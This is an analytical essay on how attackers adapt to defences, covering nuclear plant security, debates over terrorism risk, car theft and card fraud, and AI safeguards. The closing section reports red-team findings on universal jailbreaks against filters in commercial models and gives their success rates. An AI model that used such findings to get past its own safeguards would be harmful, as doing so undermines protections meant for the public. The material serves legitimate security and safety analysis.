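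The NRC still relies on this evidence. When it revised its inspections in 2026, its staff reviewed shutdowns and accident precursors going back to the start of the current inspection system, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The revisions cut direct inspection effort by 38 percent. If that cut is too deep, shutdowns and precursors should eventually increase. The NRC has much less evidence for judging security. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes a single numerical indicator of security performance, the share of time that intrusion detectors work.

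### What an attacker does to redundancy

Suppose now that someone wants to melt the fuel in the example. He can bring down the power line himself instead of waiting 20 years for the grid to fail. He then has to stop both diesels. If they are in separate rooms but one pass opens both doors, he only needs to steal that pass. Suppose he has an even chance of doing so. The chance of a meltdown is then 1/2 × 1/5, or one in ten, compared with one in 50,000 when the grid fails by accident.

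The second diesel adds nothing to the plant's safety in this attack, and neither would a third or a fourth behind the same kind of lock. Against independent accidental failures, each extra diesel would make a meltdown along this path 100 times less likely. If each diesel room needs a different pass, and the attacker has an even chance of getting each one, the chance of a meltdown falls to one in 20. The second diesel is then useful, but it only halves the risk. Common-cause failures weaken redundancy in accidents too, but engineers can estimate how often they happen, whereas an attacker looks for them.

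The tree is still useful to the people who guard the plant. The NRC requires them to identify target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operators' actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the fuel. In the example, the target set is the power line and both diesels. An attacker has to disable everything in the set, so guards who can reliably protect one diesel don't need to protect the power line as well. Identifying target sets requires knowledge of how the plant works, but no estimate of what the attacker will do.

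Guards can also back each other up, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding more guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each new guard is another person who might help an attacker. Guards may also pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

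An invented example shows how the first effect can cancel the benefit of a larger force. Suppose that one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, that an attacker with inside help always succeeds, and that each doubling of the force halves the chance that an attacker without inside help succeeds.

| Guards | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that outsiders succeed without help | Overall chance of success |
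|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% | 14.0% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The first doubling achieves almost nothing, and the second makes the site less secure. Yet an analyst who considers only outsiders would report that the risk had fallen by three-quarters. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker always finds the one guard willing to help him and that guards never watch each other. Sagan's argument doesn't imply that every site has too many guards.

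### A specified threat and mock attacks

Security analysts often write risk as

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does.

American nuclear regulation largely avoids estimating the first factor. The NRC specifies a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. The plant must be ready for these attackers however often they might attack. The NRC then tests the second factor with red-team mock attacks called force-on-force exercises.

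Under the system in use in 2025, each plant had an inspection with mock attacks every three years. Inspectors studied the plant's defences, tested attacks on a model of the site, and wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of the US special operations forces. A mock attacking force then tried to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, using simulated weapons and explosives. A second team of guards defended the plant in the exercise while the usual guards stayed on duty.

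In 2025 the NRC held 33 of these exercises, at least 31 at power plants and the rest at a factory that handles weapons-usable uranium. The defenders passed 30, failed two, and had one marginal result, meaning they saved only part of a target set. From 2018 to 2025 they failed eight exercises, with no more than two failures in any year.

Two failures in 33 is 6 percent, but with so few exercises the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. Earlier results were much worse. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), by 1998 mock attackers had caused a simulated meltdown at 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested, although the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Edwin Lyman is at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC.

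Two decades of extra security may explain only part of the fall from 47 percent of plants to 6 percent of exercises. Plants strengthened their defences after September 2001, and the NRC made them prepare for a larger attacking force, which should have made the tests harder. But owners also had years to learn what the tests involved. Nobody has tested the new defences against the old attackers, which would be necessary to measure the return to the extra security.

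### The changes of 2026

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC has run the exercises since 1991 and will stop leading them by 2028. Safford (2026), the commission's secretary, recorded the decision on 2 April in *Staff Requirements*. Plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios during the current three-year cycle. After that, each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC observes. The commissioners also want to describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, so the annual count of failures may not continue in its present form. Even if it does, there would be roughly half as many results, because each inspection in the current cycle includes one exercise, compared with two in 2025.

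Lyman objects that owners who run their own tests can arrange to win them. He also doubts that the change is legal, because a 2005 law requires tests every three years. In a fact sheet defending the new process, the NRC (2026) says it will keep the power to review and approve scenarios, and plants must still be able to defend themselves. This power addresses part of Lyman's objection, but the plan also moves away from mock attackers supplied by the NRC, and an approved scenario is a weaker test if the people playing the attackers have a reason to lose.

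In June the commission also proposed to replace many detailed security rules with general performance standards. The NRC (2026) said the proposal would concentrate on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to the industry. The summary of costs and benefits does not quantify any change in the risk of sabotage. Lyman says the proposal would also narrow the definition of sabotage, so that a deliberate meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island would not count if the public received only a small dose of radiation.

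### What a pass leaves unmeasured

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the American government stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. They reached the building that holds the uranium, painted slogans and splashed human blood on the outside, and hammered on the wall. The Energy Department, which owns Y-12 and runs mock attacks there, asked its inspector general why nobody had stopped them. He reported that a security camera had been broken for months and that guards were used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

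The activists were much weaker than any attackers in a mock assault, and they had no plan to steal uranium. They got so far because the guards didn't realise anything was happening. Guards in an exercise know an attack is coming. If they defeat 95 percent of the attacks they know about, but on an ordinary night notice only 60 percent of intruders in time, the site stops 57 percent of attacks despite its 95 percent pass rate in exercises. More training for gunfights could add at most three percentage points, while a working camera might add many more.

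In a 2003 exercise, guards at Y-12 did much better than computer models had predicted. The inspector general later found that some of them had seen the attack scenarios beforehand, so their passing was weak evidence of how they would do against attackers who kept their plans secret.

A pass also applies only to the attackers in the specification. According to Lyman, the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack from the air, whether by airliner or drone. Even a perfect score against a team on foot would not measure that danger, and it might encourage attackers to strike from the air.

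A pass rate also doesn't measure deterrence. Lyman cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because the plotters thought the airspace was defended. The airspace was not defended, so their mistaken belief may have protected the plant, and no exercise could have detected that benefit.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

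Each plant prepares for the specified threat, but a government that has to divide money among many dangers also wants to know which attacks are likely. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to estimate how likely different biological attacks were. It built an event tree with 16 steps, from how often a terrorist group would start an attack to whether it might carry out several, and asked experts to assign probabilities to the branches. It used separate models to estimate the number of deaths at the end of each path.

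The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the result in 2008. Its committee concluded in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that event trees alone were not enough, because DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on how much harm each choice would do. If the government bought enough vaccine to make an anthrax attack nearly harmless, the assessment would correctly show fewer deaths from anthrax, but it would not show terrorists switching to another germ. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

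*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the use of probabilities. It argues that governments already act on experts' guesses about what enemies will do, and that putting those guesses in words instead of numbers makes them worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, a disagreement that a number would at least have exposed.

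Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating the probability of each attack given existing defences, then estimating it again with a new defence added. They see no fundamental difference between this and the way engineers condition their estimates on what they know about a machine. They admit that analysts often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, and suggest showing officials the old and new estimates together.

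Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the difference is fundamental, because an attacker may use the estimate itself. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the third because he expects the first two to be well defended and the last two to be unlikely to succeed. The attacks that the experts rank as most likely then never happen. If he instead picks the attack they say is most likely to succeed, their prediction will come true whichever attack they name. Secrecy would solve this problem, but Brown and Cox have a second argument that applies even if the attacker never sees the ranking.

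In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Without preparation, either plan would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so it seems obvious that he will choose B and that the defender should prepare heavily for it.

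But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work. Six times in ten he learns that it will and uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which works 30 percent of the time. Preparing for B saves 900,000 lives whenever he uses B:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives saved.

Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives whenever either plan works:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The split is better only because of what the attacker can learn. These are the expected deaths in the three cases that Brown and Cox discuss, if, as they assume, an attacker who finds that both plans would work picks A:

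| Defence | He can't test either plan | He can test B | He can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The attacker in this example makes the same choice whatever the defender does, because he cares only about his chance of success, and her preparations reduce deaths without changing that chance. The defender goes wrong because she predicts his choice from her own information, but he will learn more before he chooses.

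Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. They reason that he then sometimes gives up, but he does so only when both plans would have failed. Without any defence, expected deaths are 720,000 when he can test both plans, compared with 600,000 when he has to guess.

A further example concerns past data, which is what anyone borrowing a rate of return would use. Suppose that attacks of type A have succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B 11 percent. Protecting against A looks sensible, even if some attackers switch. Brown and Cox then split the same invented records by the skill of the attackers:

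| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. It looked worse because most of the attackers who had tried it were ordinary ones. If new defences pushed everyone from A to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers, who supposedly knew that B was better, nearly always chose A. If B takes more money or effort, some of them might give up instead of switching. The defender couldn't tell from the records alone whether attackers would switch or give up.

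The argument continued in the same journal. Ezell and a colleague wrote that intelligence analysts obviously take account of what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge only the terrorists have. They also cited Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' forecasts of political events were slightly worse than random guesses. That evidence now looks weaker, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who consistently predicted such events well. But those forecasters mostly answered questions about public events, and few of the people they were forecasting had any reason to prove them wrong.

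Ezell and colleagues are right that a decision about defences implies some view of which attacks are likely, even if nobody writes it down. An analyst could also add the attacker's research to an event tree as another step, and Brown and Cox agree that such modelling is possible. However, to re-estimate the probabilities after each new defence, the analyst must predict how attackers will respond to it, and accident data can't supply that prediction.

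### What the repairs require the defender to know

The 2008 committee proposed replacing some of the guesses with decisions. In an adversary decision tree, the analyst assumes that the terrorist always chooses the branch with the greatest expected damage, instead of assigning probabilities to his choices. If a vaccine makes anthrax less harmful, the terrorist in the model switches to the next most harmful germ, and no one has to re-estimate his intentions.

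This requires the defender to know what the attacker wants, which options he has and what he believes about each. The committee assumed that he wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual in support. If he wants something else, the defender should suffer no more than the model predicts, provided the list of attacks is complete and the damage estimates are right. But she may have spent money defending against attacks he would never have chosen. The tree also leaves out how often terrorists attack, so analysts can use it to compare defences but not to estimate annual risk.

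The committee's second proposal came from Gerald Brown, who later wrote the reply to Ezell and colleagues, and two other researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School. The defender chooses her investments d, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a, and the defender then limits the harm with a response m, such as handing out vaccine she has already bought. She looks for the investments that achieve

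min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)].

This has the same logic as the game-theory models in which a defender minimises the damage from the worst attack. It needs no probabilities of attack, but it needs an estimate of damage for every pair of defence and attack. With 20 possible sets of investments and 30 attacks, that is 600 estimates, before counting responses. The committee proposed to take these estimates from DHS's models of disease, one of which it had criticised for giving results more precise than the data allowed.

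Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which requires less of the defender. She lists the probabilities she can't rule out and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, she doesn't have to know whether the attacker can test his plans. She splits her defence because the worst result is then 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 if she puts everything on B.

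Splitting is more robust, but if the attacker can't test anything, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B. If he can test only B, it leads to 36,000 fewer. A defender who wants to minimise expected deaths and is sure that one of these two cases applies should split only if she thinks there is at least a 62.5 percent chance that he can test B. The case for splitting is much stronger if he might be able to test both. The choice therefore depends on which cases she includes, and she still needs to know the plans' chances of success and how well each defence works.

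All of these methods can miss an attack that nobody has thought of. The committee recommended red-team tests to find such attacks, and called the tests a relatively cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents. It added that they reveal weaknesses but don't directly show how to divide money between different kinds of defence.

Methods that leave out the frequency of attacks can't show how large the whole budget should be. An analyst can ask how frequent attacks would have to be for a defence to pay for itself, as Stewart and Mueller did for air marshals. Suppose a plant's guards cost $30 million a year, a successful attack would cost $100 billion, and the guards cut an attacker's chance of success from near certainty to 10 percent. The guards are worth their cost if, without them, someone would attack the plant at least once every 3,000 years. The United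 States has about 54 nuclear power sites, so that is roughly one attack somewhere in the country every 55 years. An official still has to judge whether attacks would be more frequent than that, but she doesn't need an exact rate.

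## Do defences against car thieves and card fraudsters keep working?

Thieves took about one car in every 200 in the Netherlands in 1995. Because such crimes are so common, researchers can measure how well a defence works, where thieves go next and how long the benefit lasts. Attacks on airliners or power plants are too rare for this. The evidence suggests that when criminals adapt to a defence, they usually cancel part of its benefit but rarely all of it.

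### The European immobiliser

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its own key. Before manufacturers fitted them, a thief could often start a car by joining the wires behind the ignition. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records from 1995 to 2008 to measure the effect on 24 models. The device became standard in different models at different times, so they could separate its effect from those of a car's age, its model and the calendar year. They estimated

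ln(theft rate) = −0.46 × P + 0.26 × U + other effects,

where P is 1 for a car with an immobiliser, and U is 1 for a car without one once protected cars of the same model are on the road. Since e^−0.46 is 0.63, thieves stole protected cars 37 percent less often than they would have stolen similar cars before the device arrived. They stole unprotected cars 30 percent more often. Van Ours and Vollaard read the coefficients directly as percentages, which makes the fall 46 percent, but their published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts it at 40 percent. The displacement estimate is imprecise, and the true increase for unprotected cars could be anywhere from almost nothing to 67 percent.

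Simply comparing protected and unprotected cars in the same year would have shown a gap of 51 percent. Displacement inflates this gap by adding thefts of unprotected cars.

The estimates also imply that the benefit depended on how many cars had immobilisers. If old and new cars were otherwise equally attractive to thieves, total thefts would not have fallen until about 45 percent of cars were protected. Almost 90 percent of Dutch cars had immobilisers by 2010, so thieves had few unprotected cars left to steal. Steering locks had a similar history. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply and stayed low. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and many thieves switched to older ones.

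Displacement can also mean that thieves switch to a different crime. Van Ours and Vollaard found that motorcycle theft fell throughout the period, so car thieves probably didn't switch to motorcycles in large numbers.

### Trackers that thieves can't see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the car is stolen, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows that the car has one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) uses data on 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994 to compare car theft before and after LoJack arrived, allowing for local differences in factors such as policing and unemployment.

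NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version, reports that every three trackers in a central city prevented one car theft a year. This effect is surprisingly large. The LoJack cities had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents. If they had one car for every two residents, the average car had a 3.6 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and each tracker prevented about nine times as many thefts as would be expected for the car it was in.

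Professional thieves' repeated exposure helps explain this. The University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides, works out the odds for a "chop shop", a garage that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3 percent of cars have trackers and the garage takes in 50 cars a year, the chance that at least one has a tracker is

1 − 0.97^50 = 78 percent.

A chop shop that takes in 100 stolen cars has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one with a LoJack tracker. One tracker can lead the police to the whole operation, and police in Los Angeles broke up 53 chop shops this way. Thieves who can't tell which cars have trackers have to treat every car as a risk, so owners without LoJack benefit too. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people buy the device. They found no appreciable change in other crimes, but crime was changing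 quickly in these years, which made it difficult to separate LoJack's effect from other causes.

In Mexico, by contrast, Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in four states from 2001 and advertised which ones had it. According to *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013), thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52 percent, but from a much lower level, so the increase was about 22 a year. Displacement to other states, mostly nearby ones, therefore offset about 18 percent of the reduction.

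Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear displacement to other models, perhaps because buyers of stolen parts want parts for a particular car. But his estimate for other models in states without LoJack is 42 extra thefts a year, and the true figure could be as high as 138, more than all the thefts the trackers prevented. His earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The Mexican evidence shows that a visible defence can send thieves to other people's cars, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

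### A gap that thieves found late

American law never required immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit them. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on only 26 percent of the two brands' models, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025). Until 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims about as often as other owners. Then people posted videos online that showed how to steal the cars. Automotive Dive reports that theft claims for the two brands in late 2023 were 11 times as high as in early 2020.

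The cars had been easy to steal for years, but then more people found out. An estimate of their theft risk from 2019 would have been accurate at the time and badly wrong three years later, although nobody had altered the cars.

In February 2023 the manufacturers began offering software that stops the engine from starting without a key in the ignition, along with a window sticker to warn thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with the software had 46 percent fewer theft claims than eligible cars without it, and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole car. Vandalism claims were 50 percent higher, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before discovering that they wouldn't start.

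Theft claims for all eligible Hyundais, with or without the software, fell by 71 percent from their peak in mid-2023 to December 2024, when 41 percent of the cars had the software. If the software cut thefts by 46 percent in those cars and had no effect on the others, total thefts would have fallen by only about 19 percent. The rest of the fall may have come because the software discouraged thieves from trying any Hyundai, or because the fad for stealing them passed. If the first explanation is right, comparing upgraded cars with the others understates the software's benefit, the opposite of the error in the Dutch case.

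Thieves don't seem to have moved to other brands in large numbers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Hyundai and Kia's share of American car thefts fell from 21 percent in 2023 to 14 percent in 2025. Total thefts fell by 16.7 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise*. These figures imply that thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by about 57 percent over the two years and thefts of all other brands by about 30 percent. The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model in 2025.

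### How long did the immobiliser last?

Van Ours and Vollaard found that the immobiliser worked about as well in cars built up to ten years after it became standard as it did in the first cars that had it. Thieves could still steal the key or tow the car away, but both took more time and risk than hot-wiring. After about ten years, some thieves learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key.

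That discovery did not quickly undo the benefit. Russell Webster's *Is car theft a thing of the past?* (2016) summarises a British government report which found that car theft had fallen by more than 80 percent in twenty years. Webster also asks why few thieves used tools for defeating immobilisers, even though these had been available for some years. In the United States, *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that the vehicle theft rate fell by 80 percent between 1990 and 2020.

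Keyless cars, which unlock and start when they detect a radio signal from a key nearby, gave thieves another method. In a relay attack, one thief holds a receiver near the owner's front door while another stands by the car with a transmitter. The car responds as if the key were beside it, so the immobiliser works as designed but doesn't prevent the theft. In the official crime survey for the year to March 2023, thieves had manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in about 40 percent of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. Police there recorded about 130,000 vehicle thefts that year, well over 50 percent more than in 2014 but less than a quarter of the number in the early 1990s. Insurance Business reports a similar shift towards keyless methods in the United States but doesn't give the number of thefts that involve them.

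A defence doesn't have to last forever to be worth buying. An immobiliser cost about €50. If it prevented 40 percent of thefts and one car in 200 would otherwise be stolen each year, it prevented 0.002 thefts per car per year. The cost of preventing one theft was then

€50 / (0.002 × years the device works).

Over a car's life of 14.5 years, this comes to about €1,700. If thieves had defeated the device completely after ten years, the cost would have been €2,500. Van Ours and Vollaard cite an estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600, so the device would pay for itself even if it worked for only four years. Still, applying the first year's return indefinitely would overestimate the benefit.

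### Chip cards

A traditional payment card stores its details on a magnetic stripe, which a criminal can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a different code for each purchase, so copied data are of little use in a shop that requires the chip. British banks began issuing chip cards with PINs nationally in 2003, and most shops required the PIN from February 2006. The trade association UK Finance and its predecessors published these losses on British cards, in millions of pounds:

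| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card not present (online, phone, post) | 151 | 328 | 221 | 506 |
| Counterfeit | 130 | 170 | 36 | 16 |
| Lost, stolen or intercepted card | 187 | 64 | 61 | 101 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 341 | 671 |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first, because British cards still had magnetic stripes and criminals could use copies in countries without chip readers. Fraud abroad grew from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. As more countries adopted chips, criminals had fewer places to use copied stripes and counterfeit fraud nearly disappeared, so the return to chip cards grew over time.

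Meanwhile, fraud without the card present more than tripled. If all of that growth was displacement, it offset about 30 percent of the reduction in other card fraud by 2011 and nearly 190 percent by 2018. But from 2000 to 2008, online shopping grew nearly twelvefold while this type of fraud grew about 4.5-fold, so much of the increase would probably have happened without chips. Total card fraud fell from 12.4 pence per £100 spent in 2008 to 8.4 pence in 2018.

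The United States adopted chip cards later. In October 2015 the card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but some of the rise would have happened anyway.

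Banks then had to protect online payments separately. British losses from card-not-present fraud fell to about £360 million in 2023, after banks began requiring extra checks such as one-time passcodes. Losses rose to about £400 million in 2024, and UK Finance partly blamed criminals who tricked customers into revealing the codes.

### What the reviews of displacement found

Single cases may be unrepresentative, so criminologists have also reviewed large numbers of them. René Hesseling (1994) examined 55 studies. Of these, 22 found no displacement and 33 found some, but none found complete displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. The evaluations contained 574 tests for displacement or its opposite, diffusion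 of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody added protection. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests and diffusion in 27 percent. These are shares of tests, so they don't mean that 26 percent of prevented crimes moved elsewhere.

For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the two changes. They used a ratio called the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = change in (B / C) / change in (A / C),

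where A is crime in the protected area, B is crime in a surrounding zone, and C is crime in a wider control area, which allows for the general trend. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 200 to 210 around it, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The quotient is 0.01 / −0.04, or −0.25, so a quarter of the benefit moved next door. A positive quotient means that the surrounding zone benefited too. On average, displacement in the 13 studies was smaller than the reduction in the protected areas.

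This method can miss criminals who move further away. If those 40 burglaries spread evenly over a large city, no surrounding zone would show a noticeable increase. The method can also go wrong if the control area isn't independent. After a terrorist bombing in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government put police guards outside Jewish institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found much less car theft on the guarded blocks and no appreciable effect beyond them. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the result and pointed out that the police had come from unguarded blocks, which could have made those blocks a misleading comparison.

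A large experiment in Bogotá had less favourable results than the reviews. Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned extra policing and municipal services such as street cleaning among 1,919 street segments. Property crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets, but the most serious violent crime did not. People who steal for money may be more willing to go to another street than people who attack someone in an argument.

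### Rare attackers with strong motives

These results describe average criminals, many of whom want an easy opportunity. The Dutch immobiliser roughly halved thefts of the cheapest types of car, but it reduced thefts of executive cars by an estimated 15 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Police told van Ours and Vollaard that joyriders gave up more readily than professionals. An attacker who has spent years planning a hijacking is probably more like a professional than a joyrider.

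The average also matters less when some attackers would do far more harm than others. Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 attackers, and the one it misses is the most capable. It prevents 99 percent of the harm if all 100 would do equal harm, but only 50 percent if the one it misses would do half the total. Car theft is close to the equal-harm case, because a skilled thief can't make one stolen car as costly as a thousand.

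Defenders against common crimes can also see when a defence is failing. Insurers recorded the rise in Hyundai and Kia thefts month by month, but the manufacturers still took more than two years to offer a remedy. When attacks come decades apart, the first evidence that someone has found a gap may be a disaster. But attackers who seldom strike also get less practice. Car thieves and fraudsters can try a method thousands of times and copy whatever works, while a terrorist group may get only one attempt.

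## Do people who misuse AI adapt to safeguards?

Like card fraudsters, people who want an AI model's help with a crime can easily try many times. Banks publish their fraud losses every year, but AI companies publish only scattered cases of what misusers did after a model refused their requests. Most of the evidence on how misusers adapt therefore comes from red-team tests.

### What stands between a user and harmful help

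OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, a leading model, to refuse requests for help with biological and chemical weapons and with malicious hacking, according to OpenAI's system card (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. A user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again.

The refusals are backed up by filters, separate programs that read what the user sends and what the model writes. A fast filter picks out conversations on dangerous topics, and a slower one blocks replies that it judges go too far. On sets of difficult examples, the filters caught 95 percent of the risky biological exchanges and 81 percent of the risky cyber ones. An attacker can respond by looking for requests that the filters misjudge.

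A 19 percent miss rate would rarely let a whole attack through if the filters missed each exchange independently. OpenAI expects a damaging cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and even ten in a row would get through only about once in 13 million tries. But the misses aren't independent if the attacker finds one technique that works on nearly every request, just as one stolen pass opened both diesel rooms in the reactor example. Researchers call a technique for getting past safeguards a jailbreak, and one that works across a range of harmful requests a universal jailbreak. OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about single replies that slip through.

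OpenAI also monitors accounts. If someone repeatedly asks for risky help, it can apply stricter blocking, suspend the account or ban the user, who may then try to open another account. Only vetted researchers and organisations can get the most sensitive help with biology and hacking. To get it, an attacker would have to lie about who he is, steal a vetted user's login or recruit someone inside a vetted organisation. OpenAI requires extra login security from individuals who use its most capable hacking models, evidently to guard against theft.

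### What happens when the tester may adapt

Developers often test a safeguard against a fixed list of known jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who could tailor their methods to each defence and use a lot of computing power. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

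That is strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed list does little to predict how often a determined attacker would succeed. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and companies use several together. They also set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

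*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran on four commercial models in July 2026. The researchers built attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts guided the assembly of another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

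| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, an expert's attack was 12 to 26 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak. The experts mostly got more out of weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed. Random attacks can therefore show which models are weak and in which fields, but they badly understate how weak those models are against a skilled person. Even the expert results don't measure full adaptation, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that change in response to a model's answers.

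Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, show how much that exclusion can matter. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one worked on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added more safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

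AISI repeatedly broke the safeguards of a model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's fixes before launch may explain some of the difference. AISI's testers could also read the filter's reasoning and see immediately which messages it had flagged. Real attackers can't do either, so they would probably need longer.

### Success rates and effort

A tester can measure how often attacks succeed at a fixed level of effort, or how much effort it takes for one to succeed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the first measure. On the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5 percent, so the share that Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which confirms that old gaps remain closed but doesn't measure how long it takes to find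 a new one.

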